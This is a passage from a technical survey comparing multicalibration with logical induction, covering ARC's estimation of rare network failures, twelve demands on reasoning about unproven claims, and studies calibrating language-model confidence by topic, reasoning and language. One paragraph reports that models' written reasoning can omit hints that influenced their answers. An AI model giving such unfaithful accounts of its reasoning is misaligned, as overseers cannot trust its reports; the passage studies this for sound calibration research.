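A calibration audit checks some of a system's claims and assumes the others will turn out similarly. ARC rules out this assumption because it hopes to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic, which might be too rare to appear in any sample. If a catastrophe required three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million, the total chance would be 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one such catastrophe, but someone who knew about the three failures could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

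### Results so far

ARC has met or beaten its benchmark on several problems with random parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the results. Its method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the averages, covariances and higher-order statistics for each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network.

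For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the depth is fixed, the functions are polynomials and ε is at most about 1/n. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method was over 100 times as efficient as sampling in some cases. The basic technique dates from 2022, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the improvements to the goal of beating sampling.

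The theorem bounds the average squared error over random weights, so like multiaccuracy it allows large errors for a few networks. But this directly limits the size of the errors, whereas an estimator can pass multiaccuracy tests with large errors that cancel.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) returns to 3-SAT and permanents. For random 3-SAT formulas, ARC can estimate the number of solutions as efficiently as sampling, up to logarithmic factors. The method adds one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step. This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns exact counts for every formula rather than estimates for typical ones.

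Permanents show how much the distribution of a table's entries matters. If every entry is randomly +1 or −1, the products summed in the permanent are uncorrelated, and zero is already a very good guess. For a 10 × 10 table, guessing zero for the average of the 3.6 million products gives a mean squared error of about 1 in 3.6 million, and sampling would need about 3.6 million products to do as well. If the entries are randomly 0 or 1, the products are correlated, and ARC's method still falls short of sampling.

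None of these estimators weighs arguments. A network with random weights has no special structure to point out, so the explanation can be left empty. A trained network does have such structure, but ARC's researcher writes that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. The closest attempt described in *Competing with sampling* uses a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. The explanation supplies a list of coefficients that summarise the network. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to turn these coefficients into an estimate.

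## Which demands on reasoning about unproven claims does subgroup calibration meet?

Philosophers and mathematicians were listing demands on reasoning about unproven claims long before anyone defined multicalibration. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, collects twelve such demands, including calibration.

The list of twelve demands favors logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* lists seventeen, and the twelve are exactly the ones that logical inductors meet. One of the other five is that the method should run efficiently enough to use. Another, from the logician Haim Gaifman, is that a reasoner who has seen every example of a general rule should become certain of the rule. No program can satisfy Gaifman's demand and also become fully coherent in the limit, so no method could meet all seventeen.

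### The twelve demands

A program must be able to compute the probabilities and refine them over time. The other demands depend on this one, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

Two demands concern accuracy. The first, calibration, dates back to Pascal. The second, which the statistician Leonard Savage added in 1967, is that a reasoner who knows nothing specific about a claim should assign it a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. For example, the reasoner should assign 10% to the claim that a particular late digit of π is a 7.

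Four concern coherence:

- Beliefs should become fully coherent in the limit of unlimited thinking. Gaifman formalised this kind of coherence in 1964.
- Beliefs should be roughly coherent before then. Someone who knows that two claims can't both be true should give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, even before working out which is false. Good proposed one version of this, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another.
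- The reasoner should have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem.
- Nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells both called for a weaker rule of this kind, because avoiding every Dutch book takes logical omniscience.

Three of the demands concern open-mindedness. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted reasoners to avoid extreme probabilities for claims without a proof or disproof. In 2012 Abram Demski extended this to whole theories, which may have infinitely many axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the probability that all of them are true must stay above some positive number, however many there are. A reasoner who gives each axiom 90% and treats them as independent fails this when the list is infinite, because the combined probability is only about 0.003% for the first hundred and keeps shrinking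 towards zero. The third demand, from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, is that a reasoner with enough time should predict any sequence of data about as well as any computable method could.

The last two demands concern the reasoner's view of itself. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a reasoner that knows something should also know that it knows it. Self-trust means that the reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, an idea that goes back to David Hilbert's search for a logic that could prove its own reliability.

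| Demand | Does multicalibration guarantee it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No | An uncomputable predictor could pass, although patching produces one that a program can run |
| Calibration | Yes | The whole population is normally one of the groups |
| Matching the rate among similar claims | Under conditions | The similar claims must form a group in the collection |
| Coherence in the limit | No | A few incoherent forecasts can remain forever |
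| Approximate coherence | Under conditions | The incoherence must recur, and tests must have access to related forecasts |
| Conditional probabilities | No | Each forecast is for a single claim |
| No Dutch books in practice | Under conditions | Only the average profit has a limit, and only for bettors who use the listed groups |
| No extreme beliefs without proof | No | Forecasts of 100% pass if nearly all those claims are true |
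| Openness to whole theories | No | Many theories never produce an outcome |
| Predicting as well as any computable method | No | The comparison covers only the chosen collection |
| Self-knowledge | Under conditions | The population must include claims about the forecasts |
| Self-trust | No | The tests don't involve what the forecaster expects to believe later |

For Dutch books, a weighted test measures a bettor's average profit per claim, so a tolerance of 0.01 still lets someone who bets $1 on each of a million claims win $10,000. Logical induction is stricter because it rules out unlimited total profit at limited risk, but it gives no date by which the profits must stop.

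### When incoherence shows up as bias

Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 claims and their negations, and the two forecasts in each pair sum to 1.2, such as 70% for a claim and 50% for its negation. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so 1,000 of the 2,000 claims are true, but the forecasts add up to 1,200. The forecasts are too high by an average of 200/2,000 = 0.1, and any test that picks out these pairs will detect the error.

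The same argument works if some pairs sum to more than 1 and others to less. If a pair's forecasts sum to 1 + δ, its two errors y − f sum to −δ. A test can give both claims weight 1 when δ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the size of the average weighted error is half the average size of δ. A forecaster who passes this test to within α therefore has pairs whose sums miss 1 by at most 2α on average, or 2 percentage points if α is 0.01.

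To calculate δ, the test has to query the forecaster about the negation as well as the claim. This is the query access that Dwork and colleagues recommend for auditors. An ordinary multicalibration test uses only the forecast for the claim in front of it, and it can miss a great deal of incoherence:

| Pairs | Forecasts for claim and negation | True among those given 60% | True among those given 40% |
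|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% and 60% | 1,000 of 2,000 | – |
| 1,000 | 40% and 40% | – | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 60% and 40% | 1,400 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 |
| All 4,000 | | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 1,600 of 4,000 (40%) |

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, although half the pairs are incoherent. If the rows have the same proportions within every listed group, it is also multicalibrated. A test that queries the negation can separate the rows and shows that every forecast is off by 10 points. Patching would move the incoherent pairs to 50% and the others to 70% and 30%, lowering the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.23.

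The groups depend on the forecasts, and each patch changes the forecasts, so Dwork and colleagues let the tests query the current predictor in each round. The process still ends, because every correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities.

Other logical relations work similarly. If A implies B, then A can't be true more often than B. A forecaster who gives 70% to A and 60% to B across many such pairs must be at least 5 points off on average for either the A claims or the B claims.

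Garrabrant and colleagues describe a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. If the forecasts for the three outputs sum to 150% on each input, they are about 17 points too high on average. The bias is harder to detect when there are more alternatives. Forecasts of 11% for each of the ten possible values of a digit sum to 110%, but they are only 1 point too high on average, which is small enough to pass many audits.

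A large audit always misses a single incoherent pair of forecasts. Among 10,000 claims, a forecaster who gives 100% to both a claim and its negation adds only 0.0001 to the average error. If the audit tolerates an average error of 0.01, the forecaster could pass with as many as 500 pairs of probabilities that each sum to 1.2. A bookmaker can profit from just one such pair by selling the forecaster a share in each claim for a total of $1.20 and later paying out $1.

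### Claims that never get an answer

Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a program can write out leaves some sentences with neither a proof nor a disproof. Those sentences have no outcome y to compare with the forecast f, so an audit can't include them, and multicalibration allows any probability for them. Claims that are still open, such as P ≠ NP, have the same problem until somebody settles them. Garrabrant and colleagues' calibration and unbiasedness theorems for logical induction don't fill this gap either, because they cover only sentences that the axioms settle.

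It constrains the other sentences through arbitrage (profiting from inconsistent prices), as in the earlier trade in cheap shares of A and B. Because of such trades, the prices in the limit form a single coherent probability distribution over all consistent ways of settling the open sentences.

Traders also keep the prices of these sentences from settling at $0 or $1. Suppose the axioms can't disprove a sentence, but its price keeps falling towards zero. A trader with $1 can spend up to 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares grows without limit, and each might still be worth $1 because no disproof ever appears. The trader would then exploit the market, so the price has to settle above zero. If the sentence has no proof either, the price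 also has to settle below $1, by a similar argument with selling.

That still leaves a wide range. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" then settles somewhere between $0 and $1, and the theorems don't determine where. A logical inductor's price does tend to $1 for the more limited claim that no proof from the axioms shorter than today's length leads to a contradiction. This holds for any computable rule that sets the length for each day, however fast the lengths grow.

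An auditor could include unanswerable claims by pairing each one with its negation and counting one true claim per pair. This would catch a forecaster who gives 60% to both. But any two forecasts that add up to 100% would pass, whether 60% and 40% or 1% and 99%, so without answers the test measures only coherence, not calibration.

### Conditional probabilities and later beliefs

A mathematician may want to know how likely claim B is if claim A turns out to be true. Multicalibration doesn't require a forecast of this, but dividing the forecast for "A and B" by the forecast for A can sometimes provide one. Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 similar pairs of claims and gives 50% to each A and 30% to each "A and B". If both figures are right on average, A is true in 500 pairs, and B is also true in 300 of those. The ratio of 60% is then right on average across the pairs where A is true, though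 it may be badly wrong for any particular pair.

Logical inductors can also give absurd conditional probabilities at first. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market that prices A at 1 cent and "A and B" at 12 cents because its prices don't yet reflect the meaning of "and". The probability of B given A would be 1,200%, so they cap it at 100%. The conditional prices become reasonable in the long run because they form another logical inductor, one that treats A as an extra axiom.

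Multicalibration also doesn't require a forecaster to improve with time. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of a set of hard claims, half of them true, and still gives 50% after spending ten times as long on them. If the tests can't separate the true claims from the false ones, the forecasts pass both times. In logical induction, the traders get more computing time every day, so prices that stay the same eventually become exploitable if there is an efficient way to improve them.

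Multicalibration can at least prevent predictable drift if the auditor groups claims by their earlier forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 1,000 claims in January, and 700 of them are true. If the June forecasts for those claims have no average error, they must also average 70%, although they could be 90% for half the claims and 50% for the rest.

To trust its future beliefs, a reasoner needs more than an expectation that its probabilities will stay the same on average. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives a claim 50% and is sure of working out the answer later, but expects that it will then give the claim 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. Its expected later probability is 50%, the same as today's, yet it expects to end up completely wrong. A logical inductor avoids this. Its present probability for a claim, conditional on later giving that claim more than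 95%, is at least about 95%.

An auditor could test whether a system knows its own forecasts by adding claims such as "this system gives claim 17 a probability above 70%". A test with query access can compute which of these claims are true, so the system would have to give nearly all the true ones a forecast close to 100%. But the method fails for claims such as "this claim's forecast is below 50%", because any fixed forecast is at least 50 points off. Patching can't fix this, because the proof that patching stops assumes that changing a forecast doesn't change the outcome. Logical inductors can handle such claims because their tests are continuous.

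### Two research traditions

Many of these differences come from the problems that the two lines of research set out to solve.

| | Multicalibration | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Events such as loan repayments, which the auditor can observe | Truths that follow from axioms, some of which nobody can ever prove |
| Cases | A random sample from a fixed population | A sequence of sentences, with no probability distribution |
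| Purpose of testing subsets | To protect people whom a model overlooks | To find patterns that the prices miss |
| Guarantee | A stated error after a stated number of cases | Errors that disappear eventually, with no deadline |

The difference in outcomes matters least when answers do arrive, since patching works as well for primes as for loans.

Logical induction does not draw claims from a distribution, so nobody can make a logical inductor look good by choosing an easy population. The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate how many claims it will assign inaccurate probabilities to, whereas an auditor can show within a day that a forecaster isn't multicalibrated.

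An auditor's choice of groups should depend on who loses from a bad forecast. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay–Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. The company shouldn't lower its forecasts for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates, but it shouldn't rely on ancestry alone either. Multicalibration makes it look for accurate predictions within both populations, because each customer has an interest in an accurate forecast. In mathematics, a bad forecast harms the people who rely on it rather than the conjectures in the groups, so an auditor should choose groups according to how people will use the forecasts.

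Multicalibration may even suit mathematics better than lending. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that accurate forecasts can be unfair, since past discrimination may have lowered the salaries of a community's members. A lender might then have good reason to favour them more than the forecasts justify. There is no comparable reason to favour a conjecture, so accuracy can be the only aim.

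### Is coherence or calibration more basic?

The best argument for coherence is that anyone can check it without knowing any of the answers, and that fixing a failure is certain to help. For example, if a forecaster gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation, the two forecasts total 120%. Lowering each by half the excess gives 60% and 40%.

| | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
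| The claim is true | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| The claim is false | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The score improves by δ²/4 = 0.01 in either case. A calibration patch needs labelled claims and improves forecasts only on average, so it can make some of them worse. The coherence correction improves the score for every incoherent pair, even one as unusual as P ≠ NP and its negation.

Logical induction seems to support this view. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the twelve demands, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and the other ten follow, including calibration. They also note that a trader can profit without knowing what a claim means if the claim and its negation are together priced well under $1.

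But a market needs more than coherent prices to resist these traders. The theorem prover's results affect what the traders' shares are worth, so a trader can also profit by buying shares in underpriced theorems when the market's prices are consistent but wrong. The ten demands therefore follow from a rule that already rewards accuracy.

When answers are available, calibration is arguably more basic than coherence, because frequent, detectable incoherence always produces bias, but bias can occur without incoherence. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each claim in a set and 10% to its negation, when only half the claims are true. Every pair sums to 1, yet the forecasts average 40 points too high for the claims and 40 points too low for their negations. A calibration audit with query access would catch both this forecaster and the one whose pairs sum to 1.2.

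A limited reasoner also cannot be fully coherent, because full coherence requires certainty about every theorem. It can easily check that its probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to one, but finding out that one claim implies another can be as hard as proving a theorem. Calibration on a chosen list of groups requires a known amount of data and computation.

This advantage disappears for a claim like P ≠ NP, which has not yet been proved or disproved. If an AI system assigns P ≠ NP a probability of 60% but assigns 70% to a claim known to imply it, anyone can show today that at least one of those probabilities is wrong.

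## How well does it work on language models' answers?

Testers ask a language model thousands of questions with known answers, mark its replies, and check whether its probabilities are calibrated. The claim being forecast is "this reply is correct", and a group is a set of questions or replies.

The model first has to produce a probability. A common method is to show the model its own answer in a separate prompt and ask whether it is correct, allowing only "True" or "False". The confidence score is the probability the model gives to "True" divided by the combined probability it gives to the two words. If it gives 60% to "True" and 20% to "False", the score is 75%.

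### Tests from 2024

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, corrected confidence scores for four small language models. Prompts don't come with fields such as income, as loan records do, so the researchers had to create groups. One method turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and clustered similar prompts. The other asked the model yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as whether answering it takes high-school knowledge.

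The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models, with the clusters as groups. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Ordinary calibration here means sorting the confidence scores into bins and replacing each one with the accuracy observed in its bin.

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.305 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| Ordinary calibration | 0.230 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
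| Standard patching | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Modified patching | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |

The raw scores were worse than always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Ordinary calibration, which uses no groups, achieved over 90% of the best method's improvement on each of these benchmarks. Standard patching did worse than ordinary calibration because it overfitted, estimating accuracy from cells with very few replies. The modified version uses larger cells, such as all replies in a group with scores below 40%, and stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves.

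Taking groups into account made more difference within individual subjects. On law questions, the typical (root mean square) gap between confidence and accuracy was 36 percentage points for the raw scores, 22 after ordinary calibration and 9 after modified patching. Modified patching did better than ordinary calibration in 12 of the 16 MMLU subjects, but in religion its typical gap was 25 points, compared with 18 for ordinary calibration.

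In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables of personal data, images and text, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be nearly calibrated within the groups too. These models often had only 2 or 3 points of error left to remove, and finding settings that removed it could take hours of trial runs.

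The main alternative tested against multicalibration was isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that replaces each score with a new one without reversing the order of any two scores. On a small language model that classified online comments, the error in the worst group was 6.0 points. Patching reduced it to 4.3 points and isotonic regression to 3.2. On product reviews, with a different kind of network, patching reduced the error from 9.4 points to 4.7, while isotonic regression reduced it to 7.8. But patching also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%. Part of that drop comes from holding out data, since patching needs labelled cases that the model has not trained on.

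### Hundreds of models at Meta

The largest known use of multicalibration is outside language models. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that Meta runs on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. Meta's engineers often struggled to say which groups mattered, so the method asks them only for a list of features. It then works as follows:

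1. Add the current forecast to the features of each case.
2. Fit a set of small decision trees to the forecast errors and use them to correct the forecasts.
3. Repeat with the new forecasts, and stop when they no longer improve on separate validation data.

Because the forecast is one of the features, a tree can pick out a cell such as "customers in this country with a forecast above 30%". The trees serve as the weak learner described earlier, which searches for errors without checking every group.

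In live trials on 27 models, the corrected version significantly beat a version that used Platt scaling on 24 of them. Platt scaling fits a single S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones. On another platform, the method improved log loss, an accuracy score for probabilities, on 88.7% of 120 models. The gains were usually small, with a median of 1.4%, but a tenth of the models improved by more than 26%.

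Tax and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues on two points: how well isotonic regression works and how much accuracy is lost. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error across a very large number of groups by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for standard patching. On the short lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, isotonic regression by 16% and standard patching by 36%.

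The two sets of findings may be compatible. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the worst group's error in points. Tax and colleagues measured the strength of the statistical evidence for an error, so in a dataset with three million cases even a tiny gap counts as a large error. Their public tests also started from logistic regression, a simple model that a set of decision trees can improve on even when the model is already well calibrated. The live trials are better evidence of practical value, since those models already used decision trees. But the results from Meta's own platforms cover only overall accuracy and calibration, not calibration within groups.

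### Groups based on written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers a new way to form groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights are public. The questions came from MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short-answer factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. They used the True/False score as the initial confidence.

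For each benchmark they formed between 27 and 42 topic groups by clustering the questions. They formed ten more groups by having another model, Gemma4-31B, read each piece of reasoning and answer ten yes-or-no questions about it. Some of the questions were:

- Does the reasoning express uncertainty about the final answer or about a fact it needs?
- Does it treat at least two different answers as plausible and give some reason for each?
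- Does it retract or revise an earlier claim?
- Does it check a key step by another method?

Gemma received only the reasoning, without the original question, the correct answer or the confidence score. Patching then corrected the confidence scores using topic groups, reasoning groups or both. The table gives Brier scores on 14,609 replies that Fedorova and colleagues did not use for fitting.

| Forecast | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
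|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same forecast for every reply | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Ordinary calibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning groups to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

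The second row gives a baseline: the score p(1 − p) of a forecaster who knows only the model's overall accuracy p, which was 83%, 75%, 62% and 21% on the four benchmarks. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, ordinary calibration scored barely better than this forecaster, so the True/False score did little to separate right replies from wrong ones. Nearly all the improvement from 0.233 to 0.137 on MMLU came from correcting the general level of confidence. The groups then added information about which replies were right.

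The reasoning groups did better than topics on three benchmarks, but not on PopQA. Adding the reasoning groups to topics on PopQA improved the score by only 0.005, and each score had a standard error of about 0.004.

The improvement was similar with a different patching method and when Qwen3-8B labeled its own reasoning, although self-labeling gave a smaller improvement on three of the benchmarks. Fedorova and colleagues also tried groups based on the length of the reasoning and how often it used words such as "perhaps" and "however", which require no second model. These groups achieved about 60% of the improvement on every benchmark except PopQA, where they achieved about a fifth.

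### A band that looks right

An example from computer security shows what topic groups can miss. After calibration by topic, the MMLU replies in this group with confidence between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. An auditor would pass them. But the reasoning separates them into two very different sets:

| Reasoning | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
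| Considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All replies in the band | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The forecaster who gave 70% to both algebra and combinatorics showed the same pattern. Correcting the two sets separately would lower the Brier score within the band from about 0.19 to 0.15.

The sample is small. There were 53 replies in the second set, and the percentages imply 34 in the first, of which 17 were right. The difference in accuracy is still more than four standard errors. But this is one example from 39 topics, ten questions and ten confidence bands, and a search through thousands of combinations would find some large gaps by chance. The Brier scores over all the held-out replies are stronger evidence.

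The same errors recur across subjects. In six MMLU topics, including nutrition and applied ethics, replies with a raw score above 90% were correct less often than the ordinary calibrated forecast predicted if the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and more often if it didn't. This helps explain why calibrating on the reasoning groups alone also reduced the average error within topics on all four benchmarks, even though the method didn't use the topics.

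### Groups that matter and groups that expose errors

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons to include a group. A group is "externally important" if people need the forecasts to be right for it. Medical questions are an example, because a patient may act on the answer. A group is "internally important" if including it may expose errors and so improve the forecasts for everyone, even if nobody needs a guarantee for that group. Replies whose reasoning contains a correction are an example.

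The formal definition uses greedy patching, which always makes the correction that helps most. Extra groups are internally important if, at some step, correcting on one of them would help more than correcting on any of the required groups, or if the finished predictor still fails on them. Only internally important groups can improve the final Brier score, because the algorithm would make the same corrections with or without any others.

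Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an improvement. Suppose three equally common kinds of reply are right 100%, 0% and 60% of the time, and their initial forecasts are 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two kinds, patching corrects both and leaves the third at 20%, for a Brier score of 0.13. Now add a group that contains every reply. The most valuable correction then raises every 20% forecast to 80%, the average accuracy of those replies. All three kinds now have a forecast of 80%, and with a loose enough tolerance the algorithm stops there, with a worse score of 0.32.

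Adding reasoning groups to the topic groups made little difference, on average, to calibration on the topics, which is the part that matters to users. The typical error for the worst topic fell from 18 points to 17 on MMLU, rose from 21 to 26 on TriviaQA, and stayed at about 30 on PopQA.

Some of this remaining error is probably due to chance. The MMLU test has about 16 replies for each combination of topic and confidence band, far fewer than the 96 needed to measure accuracy in one combination to within 10 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence for the lower Brier scores than for calibration in every topic.

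Fedorova and colleagues also tried to predict whether human raters had judged a stored reply unsafe. Topic groups alone gave a Brier score of 0.107, and adding the ten reasoning groups lowered it only to 0.106. Adding five more questions written for this task, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the reply could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102. But the typical error in the worst topic rose from 26 points to 33, so a provider that cares most about one dangerous topic might prefer the predictor without these five questions, even though it is less accurate overall.

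For code, a problem's difficulty may matter more than its subject. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) studied four multicalibration methods with groups based on problem complexity, code length and programming language.

### Moving to new questions

A company may want to use a predictor on questions unlike those it was calibrated on. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by fitting the corrections on one benchmark and applying them unchanged to another. Four of the twelve combinations show the range of Brier scores:

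| Calibrated on | Tested on | Raw score | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |

Using topic and reasoning groups together beat using topic groups alone in all twelve combinations, and using reasoning groups alone did best in eleven. This makes sense because topics from one benchmark may fit another's questions poorly, while a description of reasoning such as "considers several plausible answers" means the same thing in both.

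But applying corrections learned on PopQA to MMLU made the forecasts worse than the raw scores. Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of PopQA questions correctly, so those corrections lower its confidence, but it answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly. Even some of the successes are modest. The reasoning groups from MMLU reduced the Brier score on PopQA from 0.382 to 0.245, but a forecaster who knew only the overall accuracy on PopQA would have scored 0.166, which is better. A labelled sample from the new domain just large enough to estimate the overall accuracy could have improved the forecasts more than all the transferred corrections did.

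### Languages as groups

Speakers of different languages are a natural set of externally important groups. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for eight model families in over 100 languages. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for five of the families on exam questions in English and 14 other languages.

| Model | English | Other languages (average) |
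|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

Olmo3 was the only family with a larger calibration error in English than in other languages, and it was poorly calibrated in those too. Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, had the smallest gap among the families that did better in English. Aya was overconfident in every language, while LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English. A single correction fitted to all of LLaMA3's replies would therefore tend to raise its confidence in English too, where it was already about right.

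A low calibration error doesn't mean the confidence is useful. Among the languages other than English, LLaMA3's calibration error was lowest in Yoruba, at 8.2 points. But its accuracy in Yoruba was 27%, barely better than guessing among four options, and its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.58). In Spanish its calibration error was higher, at 18.2 points, but its accuracy was 52% and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.72).

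A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and testers normally read its probabilities from the last one. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to this practice. Calibration was best at the last layer in English, but several layers earlier in most other languages, perhaps because training mostly on English shapes the final layers. Averaging the better layers for each language, and then correcting each language separately, reduced the error.

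*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) shows that such a correction may achieve little in practice. The study compared English with 16 African languages on translated exam questions, using seven models with up to 32 billion parameters. If a model answered the questions it was most confident about and passed the rest to a person, it could answer an average of 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate.

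Correcting the confidence scores separately for each language with Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the share of questions that a model could safely answer stayed at about 7.5%, because the correction changes the scores without changing their order, so the model still answers the same questions first. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised the share to 51%.

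Calibration within each language is therefore too weak a requirement for this purpose. A correction can change the order of replies in one language only if it uses something that differs between them, such as the topic or the reasoning. Grimbly tested only corrections that preserve the order, so it is an open question whether finer groups would help in these languages.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the models' confidence and how much from their knowledge. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were about half as accurate. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC fell to 0.54. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty.

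Asking a model to state its confidence in words did not improve calibration. In the African languages, the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. In English, the two errors were about equal.

### Labels, shifts and unreliable reasoning

All these corrections need replies that someone has marked right or wrong, to the kinds of questions the system will face. Unlike benchmarks, medical or legal conversations usually don't come with answers. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could mark the replies, though its judgments may differ from people's. The marking model's errors would then become part of the standard. If it wrongly accepts 10% of bad replies in one subject, patching will count them as good, and an audit that uses the same marks won't detect the error.

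Companies can also collect labels from users. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* reports on over 24 million interactions with AI suggestions in code editors. The labels recorded whether the programmer accepted each suggestion, not whether the code was correct. A single Platt-scaling correction for all programmers didn't consistently make the confidence scores more useful. Corrections fitted to individual programmers could help, but only for those with enough past interactions.

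A predictor can also become outdated after the labels are collected. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers only prompts distributed like those in the calibration set, and excludes prompts designed to cause errors. Similarly, MCGrad rejects corrections that make forecasts worse on the validation data, but a correction that passes this check can still make forecasts worse if the population later changes.

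Grouping answers by their reasoning carries a further risk, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Fedorova and colleagues cite experiments in which hints influenced models' answers but never appeared in the models' explanations. The researchers' method can still work in such cases if features of the text have a stable statistical link to errors in the score. Even text that clumsily hides a model's uncertainty could provide that link.

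That link can break when a developer retrains the model. Suppose a new version of Qwen is just as unsure about computer security but no longer writes down rival answers. The kind of replies that were right half the time would then be grouped with those that were right 91% of the time, and the old corrections would raise confidence in all of them. Fedorova and colleagues avoid encouraging this by never using the calibrated scores to train the model. Another developer might train on them, and other changes in training could accidentally change how the model writes, so each new version needs newly labelled replies.

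## How can beliefs about unproven claims be tested?

Open conjectures have no answer key, unlike exam questions, so a tester can't immediately check a model's probabilities for them against the correct answers. The tester can instead ask about something that will soon have an answer, such as whether the model will settle the conjecture this month. The tester can also check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, which requires no answers. Otherwise, the tester has to record the probabilities and wait until people or AI systems have settled enough of the conjectures.

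### "It is true" and "I can settle it"

A mathematician may be 95% sure that a conjecture is true but give herself only a 1% chance of proving it this year. Nobody can prove a false claim, so her chance of a proof can't exceed the probability that the conjecture is true, but it can be far lower. Forecasters can always check a prediction about whether a conjecture will be settled by a deadline when that date arrives, but they may have to wait centuries to check a prediction about whether it is true.

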